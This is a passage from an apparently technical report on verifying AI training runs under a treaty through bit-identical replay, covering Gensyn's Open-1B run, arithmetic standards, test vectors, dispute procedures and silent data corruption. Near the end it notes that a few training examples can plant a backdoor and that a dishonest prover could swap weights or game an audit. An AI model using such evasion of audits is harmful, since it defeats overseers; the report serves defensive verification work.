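| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 | 82,700 | 6.5 times |
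| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 | 159,700 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

#### Fixed order and unfinished kernels

Comparing the two 16-bit programs on one node shows most clearly how much this method slows training to make it reproducible, because the number format and the network don't affect the result. PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast. Much of that gap is probably unavoidable for a library that doesn't use the matrix units.

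Quantization made the run about 1.8 times as fast, because integer multiplications can use the matrix units without losing reproducibility. The 8-bit program still took 6.8 times as long as PyTorch on one node.

Part of the explanation is the output layer, which accounts for about a fifth of the model's matrix arithmetic and still runs on the slow 16-bit kernels. If those kernels take the same time per operation throughout the model, this layer takes up about a third of each 8-bit step. Most of the rest must come from the remaining floating-point work, such as the backward pass of attention, and from kernels less thoroughly tuned than NVIDIA's. Better engineering could speed up both without changing any bits in the result.

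#### The network

PyTorch's lead shrinks from 6.8 times on one node to 5.2 on six because the nodes used a slow type of connection, in which data from a GPU has to pass through the host computer first. PyTorch finishes its arithmetic quickly and then has to wait for the network, while RepOps spends so long on arithmetic that the waiting matters less. On a faster network, PyTorch would probably keep more of its lead.

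Gensyn's fixed-order all-reduce is slower than NVIDIA's. With 804 megabytes of gradients per GPU, it took 1.13 times as long on two nodes, 1.59 times as long on four and 3.54 times as long on six, where the difference was about two seconds per step. NVIDIA's method passes small slices of the gradient around a ring, while Gensyn's sends the whole gradient in every exchange. Six nodes also need extra exchanges because six is not a power of two.

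#### Hashing

Hashing took about six seconds per step regardless of the number of nodes. That was 5 percent of the step time on one node and 21 percent on six, where each step is shorter. Over the whole run, hashing took about five and a half days.

The arithmetic would be just as reproducible without the hashes, but an auditor would have nothing to check most steps against. Hashing was slow because the program first copied everything from the GPUs to the host processors. Gensyn plans to compute the hashes on the GPUs, which should remove nearly all of the delay. A prover could also hash only the steps where it saves a checkpoint.

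Donaghy and colleagues report that reproducibility slows training by about a factor of five, excluding hashing. With hashing, the six nodes processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch.

#### Model quality

At the end of training, Open-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats higher than the PyTorch model's, which means that Open-1B gave the correct next token about 18 percent less probability on average.

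That gap is large, equal to the drop in Open-1B's own loss on held-out text between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens, from 2.78 to 2.58. Quantization is the likely cause, because fixing the order of addition changes the rounding errors without making them systematically worse. A full run with the reproducible 16-bit kernels would have settled the question, but Gensyn did not do one.

Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size that trained on ten times as much text. Gensyn says the slowdown was one reason it trained Open-1B on less.

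### Gensyn's interest and the lack of outside audits

Gensyn has a commercial reason to present the method as ready, because it sells products that depend on reproducible computation. The company, which is backed by the investor a16z crypto, runs Delphi, a prediction market in which AI models decide the outcomes. Anyone can rerun a model's decision with Gensyn's proprietary software, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. A Gensyn token has traded on crypto exchanges since April 2026, and Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* lists "auditable training" products among the company's plans for the third quarter of that year. This commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and some of them are unflattering to Gensyn.

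If the prover and the auditor both use the proprietary RepOps library, a match shows that the library gives consistent results, but not that it computes what its description says it does. A better test would use a second library, written independently to follow a published standard.

With a closed library, auditors also depend on its owner to keep old versions available. Gensyn warns in the documentation for its separate inference product that one release changed the output bits of a normalization kernel, so some earlier results may fail a check with the current version. It advises users to check old results with the version that produced them. Under a treaty, the parties would have to archive the software along with the checkpoints.

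No independent audit of Open-1B appears to have been published by early December 2026. The best evidence from the run itself comes from the six times Gensyn had to restart training from an earlier checkpoint, when it used the hashes of the repeated steps to check each restart. But those steps ran on the same kind of cluster both times, so the comparison tests run-to-run determinism, not agreement between different chips. Donaghy and colleagues list the hardware that the replay program supports but don't say how many steps anyone has replayed on each kind.

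Outsiders have looked at related work. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026), which presents the method behind RepOps, won the best poster award at a leading security conference in May 2026. Trail of Bits' *Gensyn Buyback-and-Burn Vault* (2026) is a one-week security review of code for Gensyn's token and does not concern the training run.

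## Writing the standard and testing whether a chip meets it

Gensyn could define Open-1B's arithmetic in its own code because it wrote the kernels for every kind of machine that replays the run. Parties to a treaty would each use their own chips, compilers and libraries, so they would need a written standard that their engineers can implement separately, and tests to check whether each implementation follows it.

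### What the annex has to fix

The text has to determine every bit that goes into a state hash.

| Subject | What the annex has to state |
|---|---|
| Formats | The value of every bit pattern, and which numbers share a scale factor |
| Operations | A formula for each layer, loss function and optimizer, broken down into elementary operations, with each fused multiply-add marked |
| Rounding points | Every place where a result gets shorter, and the rounding rule there |
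| Special values | The results of overflow and invalid operations, the treatment of subnormal numbers, the sign of zero |
| Sums | The order and grouping of every addition, or a requirement that the sum be exact until a final rounding |
| Data and random numbers | The order of the training text, the generator, the seeds, and the position that each random value depends on |
| Hashing | Which tensors go into the hash, in what sequence and byte layout |
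| Updates | How a new version takes effect, and which version applies to a given run |

Written descriptions of arithmetic tend to contain mistakes, as the descriptions of the MI300X and of Open-1B's all-reduce did. The annex should therefore come with a reference program, which can be slow as long as it is simple, and should state whether the text or the program takes precedence when they disagree.

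### What existing standards leave open

IEEE 754-2019 fixes the results of basic operations but is much looser about everything else. It recommends, but doesn't require, that exponentials and similar functions be correctly rounded and that programming languages let users ask for reproducible results. It also allows a sum to add its terms in any order. A new edition may be coming, since IEEE's *Currently active working groups and projects* includes a project on 754.

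#### The microscaling specification

The specification for block formats such as MXFP4 comes from engineers at seven companies, including AMD and NVIDIA. Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, call the precision and order of a sum "implementation-defined". They also leave these points to the chipmaker:

- which of the formats to support, so two compliant chips may have none in common
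- what an invalid number becomes when a chip converts it to a 4-bit or 6-bit number or an 8-bit integer
- what a number stands for if its scale takes it beyond the 32-bit range
- where the scales and the numbers go in memory, which would change a hash of the raw bytes
- how to choose the scale of a block

The choice of scale can change results considerably. The specification recommends setting the scale by dividing the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest number by the largest power of two in the short format, which is 4 for MXFP4. If the block's largest number is 1.9, the scale is 1/4. Dividing 1.9 by 1/4 gives 7.6, but the format's largest value is 6, so the chip stores 6, which stands for 1.5. With a scale of 1/2, it would store 4, which stands for 2. A maker could reasonably prefer the second scale because it gives a smaller error here. Its chip would then store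 different numbers from a chip that follows the recommendation, even before either multiplies anything.

#### IEEE P3109

IEEE is preparing P3109, a standard for machine learning arithmetic. Its standards body, IEEE SA, authorized the project in February 2023 and lists no approved standard from it. The most recent full draft appears to be the June version 4.0 of the *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (IEEE Working Group P3109, 2026), which carries a notice prohibiting its use for conformance purposes. In October, three of its editors still called it a draft in *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026).

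A treaty annex could borrow its style of definition, in which each operation converts its inputs to real numbers, computes the exact result, and rounds that result to the output format. The editors check these definitions mechanically against a formal specification. The formats also have only one zero and one "not a number" code, which removes two common reasons for mismatched hashes.

The draft defines a dot product (a sum of products) with a single rounding at the end, as an exact-sum treaty would need, but it doesn't require chips to provide this operation. The mandatory operations are simpler ones, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in two 8-bit formats and one 4-bit format. For fused multiply-adds, the chipmaker chooses at least one longer format for the running total, so one conforming chip could offer only FP16 and another only bfloat16.

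Makers may also provide approximate operations under different names. They must declare each operation's largest error, counted in steps from one representable number to the next. In one of the draft's examples, the declared limit for a dot product is 2^32 − 2^24 − 1 steps for most inputs, which permits any finite answer. These declarations may help a buyer choose a chip, but a verifier who compares hashes can't use them.

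P3109 includes three variants of random rounding, which can give different results from the same random bits. For example, if a number lies 3/8 of the way from one permitted value to the next larger one, and the generator supplies the two-bit random number 2, variant A rounds down and variant B rounds up. An annex would have to name the variant and prescribe the random bits, which the draft leaves to the user.

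The formats have changed during drafting. According to *P3109 Update re Exponent Bias*, the group voted in April 2025 to lower the exponent bias, the constant that a chip subtracts from the stored exponent, by one. The aim was partly to match the widely used 8-bit formats of the Open Compute Project. The June 2026 draft has the higher bias again. In that draft's format with four significant bits, the byte 01001000 stands for 2, but it stands for 4 in the corresponding Open Compute format. If a treaty cited "the P3109 format" without a version number, the same byte could be read as either of two values that differ by a factor of two.

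### A sample clause for one matrix multiplication

The clause below specifies how to multiply two MXFP4 matrices and return the result in bfloat16. The exact sum, the two roundings and the rule for an exact zero come from Rhyner and colleagues. The other rules for special values are one possible choice.

1. **Inputs.** Each row of A and each row of B has K numbers in MXFP4, where K is a multiple of 32. Numbers 1 to 32 share the first scale, numbers 33 to 64 the second, and so on, counted before any division among chips.
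2. **Sum.** For row i of A and row j of B, s = A_i1·B_j1 + … + A_iK·B_jK, without any rounding.
3. **Rounding.** Round s to the nearest 32-bit floating-point number, then round that number to the nearest bfloat16 number. In both steps, a tie goes to the number whose last bit is zero.
4. **Small results.** If s is exactly zero, return +0. Keep subnormal results. If a nonzero s rounds to zero, keep its sign.
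5. **Overflow and invalid inputs.** If s rounds to more than the largest finite number, return infinity with the sign of s. If any scale in either row is "not a number", return the hexadecimal code 7FC0.
6. **Freedom.** The operator may use any chip, program and order of addition that returns these bits.

The third rule has two steps because matrix units usually produce a 32-bit total first. Rounding directly to bfloat16 would sometimes give a different number, so the clause has to specify one procedure.

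A clause with a prescribed order would need a much longer second rule, and its sixth rule would leave the operator far less freedom.

#### Test vectors for the clause

A good test uses inputs for which a likely mistake changes the answer. Each product in the table comes from a different block, and all other products are zero.

| Nonzero products | Required result | Likely wrong result |
|---|---|---|
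| 2^24, 1, −2^24 | 1 | 0, if the chip rounds each running total to 24 bits |
| 1, 2^−8, 2^−30 | 1 | 1.0078125, if it rounds directly to bfloat16 |
| 2^128, −2^128, 1 | 1 | "Not a number", if it turns large products into infinity |
| 2^−130 | 2^−130 | 0, if it replaces subnormal numbers with zero |
| 1, −1 | +0 | −0, if it rounds downward |
| −2^−254 | −0 | +0, if it treats every zero alike |

The tester should repeat the first test with the numbers in other positions, since a chip that cancels the two large numbers first gives the right answer despite the fault. The tester should also try numbers larger than 2^24, because a unit with a wider window fails only when the gap between the large and small numbers is bigger.

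### Why random tests are not enough

An inspector can test a small operation on every possible input. Adding two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 cases. A fused multiply-add of two 8-bit numbers and a 32-bit running total has 2^48 cases, which would take about three days to test at a billion per second. But a dot product of two MXFP4 blocks has 272 bits of input, which gives about 8 × 10^81 cases, too many to test exhaustively.

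Testing a chip on random inputs can limit its likely error rate but can't show that it never makes errors. After a million random tests without an error, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about three in a million. Multiplying the numbers for 16,384 tokens by a matrix with 16,384 columns gives 268 million results. At three errors per million, about 800 of them would be wrong, and a single wrong one can change the hash. The limit on the error rate also assumes that the numbers in training resemble those in the test.

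Some faults can also be limited to particular matrix sizes. Yang and colleagues found a bug in NVIDIA's cuBLAS that drops the last few products of some very long sums. For a sum of 8,648 products, the library works in steps of 64, which gives 135 full steps and 8 products left over. It assigns 15 steps to each of nine groups of threads and leaves out the last 8 products. With matrices full of ones, the answer should be 8,648, but cuBLAS returns 8,640.

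The bug affected 60 of 110,813 random matrix shapes in 16-bit tests on NVIDIA's GB300. In another test, 9.5 million multiplications with shorter sums showed no errors, so an inspector who tried only those lengths would have approved the library.

Random tests are still good for finding errors, especially with the precautions that Yang and colleagues took. They ran their tests once with ordinary random numbers and once with numbers of very different sizes, because numbers of similar size can hide a change in grouping. They also ran one test on a deliberately broken kernel to check that the test would catch it. Under a treaty, inspectors should also keep some test inputs secret so that nobody can tune a library to pass.

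Inspectors should compare results bit for bit. Rhyner and colleagues warn that the usual practice of accepting small differences between a kernel and its reference could let many incorrect kernels pass.

### Finding the order of addition from outside

If the annex prescribes an order of addition, inspectors may have to check that a closed-source library follows it. Yang and colleagues find a library's order with a test like the one that revealed the order inside matrix units. They place a tiny number r and the large numbers L and −L among the terms of a sum and set every other term to zero. For 16-bit inputs, L is 1,024 and r is 2^−15, which is so small that it is lost to rounding when added to L.

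In one example, the sum has 576 products, numbered from 0. The tiny number r stays at position 0, while the large numbers L and −L move along the sum side by side. As long as L is in the same part of the sum as r, r is lost when the two are added, and the answer is zero. Once L and −L are both in a later part, they cancel there, and the answer is r.

The answer was zero until L reached position 192, and then it was r. It returned to zero when L was at position 383 and −L at 384, so there had to be another boundary between those two positions. The library therefore splits the sum into three parts of 192 products.

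The researchers record such findings in a descriptor called GEMMDesc. For this sum, it would list the three contiguous parts of 192 and the other choices that affect the bits. Two programs with the same descriptor should return the same bits, so a prover could declare a descriptor for every matrix multiplication in a run.

A library may use a different descriptor for each matrix shape, and there are too many shapes to probe one by one. But cuBLAS uses a limited set of methods. Yang and colleagues used 8.25 million queries to find every method it has for multiplying a matrix by a vector, then built a table of descriptors for each chip and library generation. Seven of the methods appear only for extremely long vectors or sums, so an inspector who tested only typical shapes would miss them.

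GEMMDesc is not yet sufficient for chips from different makers. It assumes that a matrix instruction adds its products exactly and rounds once, but many real units cut off digits before adding. The tests couldn't expose this problem because they compared two programs on the same chip, so the same matrix unit did the arithmetic for both. A treaty version would need another field describing the unit's internal rounding. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured whether a descriptor gives the same bits on different machines.

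### Comparing compiled programs without running them

Yang and colleagues also wrote a checker that reads two compiled kernels and decides whether they will always return the same bits. It follows each kernel's instructions and builds a tree for each output that shows which inputs the kernel combines and in what grouping. It ignores harmless swaps, such as b + a for a + b. Then it reduces each tree to a short signature and compares the signatures.

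The checker is designed never to group together two programs whose outputs differ. If it can't follow part of a program, it puts that program in a separate group, so it may separate programs whose outputs are the same. The researchers compared its groups with the actual output of 51,152 compiled versions of kernels on NVIDIA's GB300 and 4,500 on AMD's MI300 generation, and found no group that contained programs with different outputs.

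| Kernel | NVIDIA versions | Groups: checker / actual | AMD versions | Groups: checker / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 6,304 | 1 / 1 | 72 | 4 / 4 |
| Sums along various axes | 2,304 | 204 / 81 | 1,920 | 144 / 87 |
| Softmax | 144 | 8 / 4 | 120 | 10 / 3 |
| Layer normalization | 144 | 19 / 9 | 120 | 20 / 3 |
| FlashAttention | 2,720 | 2,655 / 266 | Not tested | |

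The checker works very well for plain matrix multiplication but is nearly useless for FlashAttention, a common attention kernel. It put almost every FlashAttention version in its own group, so an operator who wanted to change an approved attention kernel would often get a false alarm and need other evidence that the new kernel gives the same results.

Each checker compares programs for one maker's chips, and no one has reported comparing an NVIDIA program with an AMD program. The NVIDIA checker also reads PTX, an intermediate form, so it can't detect changes the assembler makes later. It is therefore better suited to approving a new version of a kernel that has already passed on the same type of chip than to approving a new type of chip.

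### Java's strict floating point

The programming language Java's original rules were meant to make floating-point results identical on every computer. Enforcing them slowed programs on the x87 floating-point units then common in personal computers, because those units kept intermediate results in wider registers. Starting with version 1.2, released in 1998, Java let intermediate results exceed the normal range of exponents unless programmers marked their code with the keyword "strictfp".

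HowToDoInJava's *Java strictfp Keyword* gives the example of a program that doubles the largest 64-bit number and then halves it. Under the strict rules, the doubling overflows and the answer is infinity, but some x87 processors could return the original number under the relaxed rules.

In 2021, Java 17 made the strict rules universal again, which OpenJDK's *JEP 306* describes as restoring the original semantics. By then, ordinary processors had newer instructions that followed the strict rules without the extra work. OpenJDK's *javac changes for JEP 306* notes that "strictfp" was not commonly used.

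An AI agreement could face the same pressure. If an important party's chips ran the standard arithmetic slowly, that party would have a strong reason to ask for an exception. Java's history also suggests that few developers would choose a strict mode if it were optional.

### Video coding's move to exact integers

Video compression had a problem even closer to the one in training. A video encoder predicts most pictures from earlier ones and sends only the differences. The encoder and the viewer's decoder each reconstruct the picture with a calculation called the inverse transform. If their results differ slightly, they predict the next picture from different values, and the error can grow. *H.263 Video Codec Performance with a Fast 8x8 Integer IDCT*, by Tavares, Silva and Navarro, calls this growing error "drift".

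The older standards dealt with drift by setting a tolerance. *Accuracy requirements standardization for 8x8 IDCT* (Sullivan, 2005) explains that MPEG-1, MPEG-2 and several others allowed any inverse transform that was close enough to the ideal one. The accuracy standard, IEEE 1180, also set how often an encoder had to send parts of the picture without prediction, which removes accumulated drift. A replay that starts from a declared checkpoint limits drift in a similar way.

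H.264, a video standard from 2003, removed the mismatch by using a whole-number transform. Malvar, Hallapuro and colleagues explain in *Low-Complexity Transform and Quantization in H.264/AVC* that a device can compute this transform exactly with additions and shifts in 16-bit arithmetic. Richardson (2003) notes in *H.264 / MPEG-4 Part 10 : Transform & Quantization* that it is based on the older transform but differs in fundamental ways. The designers chose a new calculation that was easy to do exactly, rather than demanding identical bits from the old one. CertiSum similarly depends on MXFP4, and Open-1B on 8-bit integers.

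The older video standards later got an exact option too. *MPEG-C* specifies one fixed-point transform that falls within their tolerances, so a device can adopt it and still comply with the old rules. An AI agreement could likewise start with a tolerance and later add an exact arithmetic whose results fall within it. Parties could then move to exact replay one at a time.

### Versions, drivers and new chips

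IEEE 1180 was withdrawn while the video standards still referred to it. In *IDCT Specification*, Sullivan (2004) proposed replacing every reference with text that imposed identical requirements, and ISO/IEC (2006) published a replacement for IEEE 1180 with essentially the same requirements. Treaty drafters can avoid this problem by copying the rules they need into the annex. This would also protect the treaty from changes in a standard like P3109, whose draft has had seven releases in less than three years.

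Each declaration should name the version of the annex that applied when the run began, and verifiers should use that version even years later. Java does this in a small way. Every compiled Java file carries a version number, and according to OpenJDK's notes on the return to strict rules, the software that runs the file accepts certain combinations of markings only in files of version 61 or later. If the parties adopt a new arithmetic, the simplest rule is to apply it only to runs that start afterward.

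#### Software updates

Drivers and libraries are updated much more often than treaties, and any update can change a program's results. Operators could distribute finished machine code so that the driver doesn't retranslate the program, or they could declare the driver as part of the approved setup. After any update, they should rerun the test vectors, use the checker where it works, and replay a few recorded steps whose hashes they already know. The replay is particularly useful because it tests all the software together on realistic numbers.

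A library update can also correct one result while breaking another. On the GB300, cuBLAS 13.1.1 met the conditions for dropping products in 193 of 12,282 shapes and version 12.8.5 met them in 309, with no shape in common. For a sum of 57,608 products, the newer version is correct, while the older one drops eight of the products.

If a prover discovers such a fault partway through a run, every hash since the fault already depends on the wrong sums. The annex therefore needs a procedure for honest mistakes. The prover could report the affected steps and hand over the faulty program, which the verifier would use for those steps only. Otherwise, the prover would have to restart from the last good checkpoint, which could waste weeks of computing.

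#### New chips

Inspectors should approve a chip separately for each number format and matrix instruction. Yang and colleagues found that two matrix instructions on the GB300 return the same bits for 16-bit inputs but not for 8-bit floating-point inputs. A chip that passed with one instruction could fail after a compiler switched to the other.

How easily a new generation of chips can join the standard depends on how the annex defines sums. If the annex requires the exact sum, as in the sample clause, a new chip only has to pass the tests, and the text can stay the same. If it prescribes the sixteen-product blocks of NVIDIA's H100, a chip with larger blocks can't use its matrix unit normally, and its owner will want to renegotiate the annex. The parties could require unanimous consent for any change to the prescribed results, while letting each party introduce new hardware as soon as inspectors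 confirm that it passes the tests.

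## What bit-identical replay proves to a distrustful party

Suppose two rival governments have adopted a canonical arithmetic, and inspectors have approved the chips on both sides. If the verifier replays one step of the prover's run on its own machine and gets the hash the prover declared, it can be practically certain that the two results are identical, because nobody knows how to construct two different inputs with the same hash under a standard function such as SHA-256.

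With bit-identical replay, the verifier no longer has to judge how much error an honest chip could produce. Checks that allow a tolerance depend on that judgment, and *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) warns that a cheater can accumulate small changes that each stay within the limit.

### From one step to a whole run

A match covers only the steps the verifier has recomputed. To confirm a whole run, as Gensyn hopes volunteers will do for Open-1B, auditors have to check the initial weights and every step.

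The hash has to cover everything that influences the next training step. Xia and colleagues include the optimizer's running averages and step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. If the hash covered only the weights, a prover could change every later update by substituting different optimizer averages at a checkpoint. The hashed record must also identify the program and the data. When the researchers left out the training specification, their system did not detect that a different base model had replaced the declared one.

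With a shared arithmetic, neither government has to trust the other's chips. Each side can bring its own machine to the guarded facility where the replay takes place. Both machines replay the same step, and each side relies on the one it trusts. This matters because it is very hard to convince two rivals that the same processor is free of hidden changes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey that found no single technique good enough against a highly capable adversary.

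The arrangement also protects an honest prover. A verifier that falsely reported a mismatch would have to explain why the prover's machine, and perhaps a third country's, returned the declared hash. Exact replay also makes it harder for a prover to hide information in its results. Cankaya and colleagues point out that results nobody can reproduce exactly leave room to do this.

### Settling a disagreement

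When two parties get different results for a long stretch of training, a neutral referee can find out who is wrong without repeating all the work. Verde, the dispute procedure for which Gensyn built RepOps, does this with a method called refereed delegation. The parties narrow their disagreement down to a single operation, and a referee with little computing power recomputes it.

#### Finding the step

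Suppose both parties have run all 80,957 steps of a model like Open-1B. They agree on the initial state and disagree on the final one. They compare hashes for a step in the middle. If the hashes match, the disagreement began later, and if they differ, it began at that step or earlier. Each round halves the number of steps in question. Since 2^16 is 65,536 and 2^17 is 131,072, the parties never need more than 17 rounds. Here is the search when the results first differ at step 52,005:

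| Round | Step compared | Hashes | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,478 | Match | 40,479 |
| 2 | 60,717 | Differ | 20,239 |
| 3 | 50,597 | Match | 10,120 |
| 4 | 55,657 | Differ | 5,060 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 15 | 52,002 | Match | 3 |
| 16 | 52,003 | Match | 2 |
| 17 | 52,004 | Match | 1 |

Halving keeps the number of comparisons small, but it can require a lot of recomputation if the parties did not record hashes during training. A party that saved only its initial and final states would have to rerun half the training to get the hash for the first midpoint. The next midpoint would require rerunning another quarter, and so on, until the party had repeated nearly the whole run.

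Arun and colleagues therefore have each party save N checkpoints during training and compare all their hashes at once. The parties then rerun only the interval where the disagreement began, again saving N checkpoints, and repeat this until they reach a single step. The share of the run they have to repeat is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

This is about 5 percent for 20 checkpoints and 1 percent for 100. Storing the 32-bit weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would take a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100.

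Open-1B has a checkpoint every 100 steps, so the parties would have to rerun at most 100 steps. At the run's median speed of 28 seconds per step, that would take a cluster like Gensyn's about 47 minutes.

#### Finding the operation

Each party then hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed step, in an agreed order, and the referee looks for the first entry where the two lists of hashes differ. In Verde, a party's operation hashes combine into the hash it has already given for the whole step, so it cannot change its account during the dispute. A treaty that used this procedure would have to define its state hash in the same way.

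What the referee does next depends on how the two entries differ:

- **The operation or its connections.** The referee checks which version matches the declared program and does not need to calculate anything.
- **An input.** The input comes either from the starting state or from an earlier operation, and the parties already agree on both. The referee asks for a short proof that the input belongs there, which only the honest party can supply.
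- **An output.** The referee recomputes the operation from the agreed inputs.

Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can also check a smaller part of the operation. For a matrix multiplication, this could be one disputed entry of the result, perhaps a sum of 16,384 products. An ordinary laptop could compute that sum under the canonical rules almost instantly, so the referee would not need an AI chip from either side.

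The procedure relies on both parties using the same arithmetic, because two honest parties whose chips round differently would probably get different results at one of the first matrix multiplications.

Verde guarantees that the referee accepts the right result if at least one party is honest. If both are dishonest and give different results, the referee exposes one of them but accepts the other's wrong answer. If both give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to settle. This is a serious limitation among paid strangers, who might collude or rent the same faulty data center. Rival governments have much less reason to agree on a false record.

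### How many steps to check

A verifier that can't afford to replay the whole run can check steps at random. If the prover has falsified a fraction p of the steps, the probability that k random checks find at least one false step is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.01 and k = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 percent. The formula assumes the verifier could pick the same step twice, which hardly matters when it checks only a small part of the run. The last column of the table assumes the verifier never repeats a step.

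| False steps out of 80,957 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8,096 (10%) | Over 99.9% | About 30 |
| 810 (1%) | 95% | About 300 |
| 81 (0.1%) | 26% | About 2,900 |
| 1 | 0.37% | 76,910 |

Random checks are good at finding widespread falsification but very poor at finding a single false step, because the chance of finding one equals the fraction of the run that the verifier replays.

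A single false step can also be a serious violation. Xia and colleagues point out that later steps still pass, because the prover computed them correctly from the altered state. In principle, a prover could replace all the weights in one step with those of a model trained in secret, and every other step would replay perfectly. The verifier would probably notice such a large change if it compared consecutive checkpoints. A smaller change would be harder to spot, and Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few training examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

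The distance between checkpoints affects how much compute these checks take. With Open-1B's checkpoints, a verifier that picked 300 steps at random would have to replay about 16 percent of the run to reach them all. It should also compare the hashes of the steps it replays along the way, which would raise its chance of finding a single false step from 0.37 percent to about 16 percent.

#### Choosing suspicious steps

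Xia and colleagues tested whether a verifier would need fewer checks if it focused on unusual steps. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and altered five of them. They ranked the steps by sudden changes in the loss and unusually large or small weight updates, and assigned about 80 percent of the checks to the top 15 percent of steps.

In three runs where the altered steps used four times the declared learning rate, the verifier needed 19 checks for a 90 percent chance of picking an altered step, compared with 74 if it chose steps at random. When the altered steps skipped the weight update, it needed 92 checks in two runs and 33 in the third. The researchers could calculate these numbers only because they knew which steps they had altered. A prover that knew the ranking rule could choose a kind of cheating that the rule tends to miss, so a verifier should keep a large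 share of its checks random.

The prover must also commit to its records before it learns which steps the verifier will check. In *ReplayAudit*, the prover first hands over a hash that fixes all the records, and a public source of random numbers then selects the steps. *ReplayAudit* tested a version of this with locally generated random numbers on a 100-step run that contained three false entries. The eighth of the ten selected checks exposed one of them, a reported update size of zero where the replay gave about 0.085. Training took about six minutes and the audit about two and a half. Training and replay used the same type of chip, so the test supports the sampling procedure but doesn't show that chips from different makers would agree.

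### False alarms from faulty chips

Once every conforming chip rounds the same way, rounding cannot cause a mismatch, but a hardware fault still can. A faulty chip can return a wrong result without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.

These faults are rare on any one chip but happen regularly in a large cluster. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at the Chinese company ByteDance, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 19 hours.

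Other developers' figures are similar. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini, and six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3. According to *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centers cause silent errors despite passing factory tests.

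If such an error occurs in the prover's run, the wrong number becomes part of the declared state, and an honest prover fails the check at that step. At ByteDance's rate, a 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs would have about 11 incidents. If each spoiled one step of an 80,957-step run, 300 random checks would have about a 4 percent chance of including at least one of those steps. The real chance could be higher, because a faulty GPU may spoil many steps before anyone removes it.

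The prover can reduce this risk by looking for faults while it trains. Lei and colleagues' system does this with 0.86 percent overhead. It makes quick approximate checks of the GPUs' calculations and repeats any suspicious calculations to compare the bits. Rounding in low-precision floating point can set off these quick checks by mistake, a problem that integer arithmetic avoids. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes an exact check that needs no error threshold, though a fault in the checking calculation itself can still raise a false alarm.

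#### Retesting a mismatch

A mismatched hash gives no hint of its cause. The parties could investigate in this order:

1. The verifier repeats the step on other chips, preferably from another maker and with separately written software. If any replay returns the declared hash, the step is cleared, because a random fault would practically never produce that hash by accident.
2. If the new replays agree with one another but not with the declared hash, the prover repeats the step on its own chips while the verifier watches.
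3. If the prover now gets the verifier's result, its original calculation was wrong, through either a fault or falsification. If it gets its old result again, the two sides search for the first differing operation and have a referee recompute it.
4. A prover that blames a fault tries to find the defective chip.

Exact arithmetic makes the last task easier. ByteDance engineers do something similar when they suspect a fault (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, *SDCs in the Wild*, 2026). They divide the cluster into two halves that process the same data and compare hashes at a few points to find the part of the cluster where the results diverge. They then replay the problematic step on the suspect GPUs and on a healthy group, and trace the first intermediate result that differs to a GPU. In ByteDance's cases, training resumed within an hour of isolating the faulty part, and confirming the defective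 GPU took up to another hour.

But the fault may not appear again. Among the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the share of replays that reproduced the error ranged from 100 percent to one in 100 million. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run diverged. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of ByteDance's defective GPUs. An honest prover may therefore be unable to show which chip failed, and a dishonest one could claim a fault that never happened.

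If the prover hashed each GPU's partial gradient before the all-reduce, the parties could tell which GPU's contribution was wrong, even if that GPU now worked correctly. They could also compare the number of faults the prover reports with the normal number for a cluster of its size. Three times the normal number would justify a closer inspection.

If a state is corrupted, the safest rule is for the prover to return to the last confirmed checkpoint and repeat the training from there. The verifier should not accept the corrupted state as a new starting point, because that would give a dishonest prover an approved way to change the weights. The prover would lose less work if the verifier checked recent steps throughout the run instead of waiting until the end.

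### What a match does not show

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI agreements into four tasks. The verifier has to establish that:

- the prover produced its declared models and outputs as claimed
- those models, data and code have the properties the rules require
- the declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centers
- there are no hidden data centers or large hidden collections of chips

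Replay addresses only the first.

#### Undeclared chips and runs

A prover could truthfully declare one training run and carry out another in a secret data center. It could also misuse declared chips. If it says a run took 30 days when it took 20, the hashes will still match, and the chips will have had ten days for other work. To detect such misuse, Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared work with power measurements or with the data that passes between chips. For hidden data centers, they rely partly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

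A final training run's hashes contain no trace of earlier failed attempts, even if those attempts used a lot of computing, as Gensyn's did before Open-1B's final run. If a treaty limits the total computing used to develop a model, provers must declare failed runs too.

#### Whether the program is permitted

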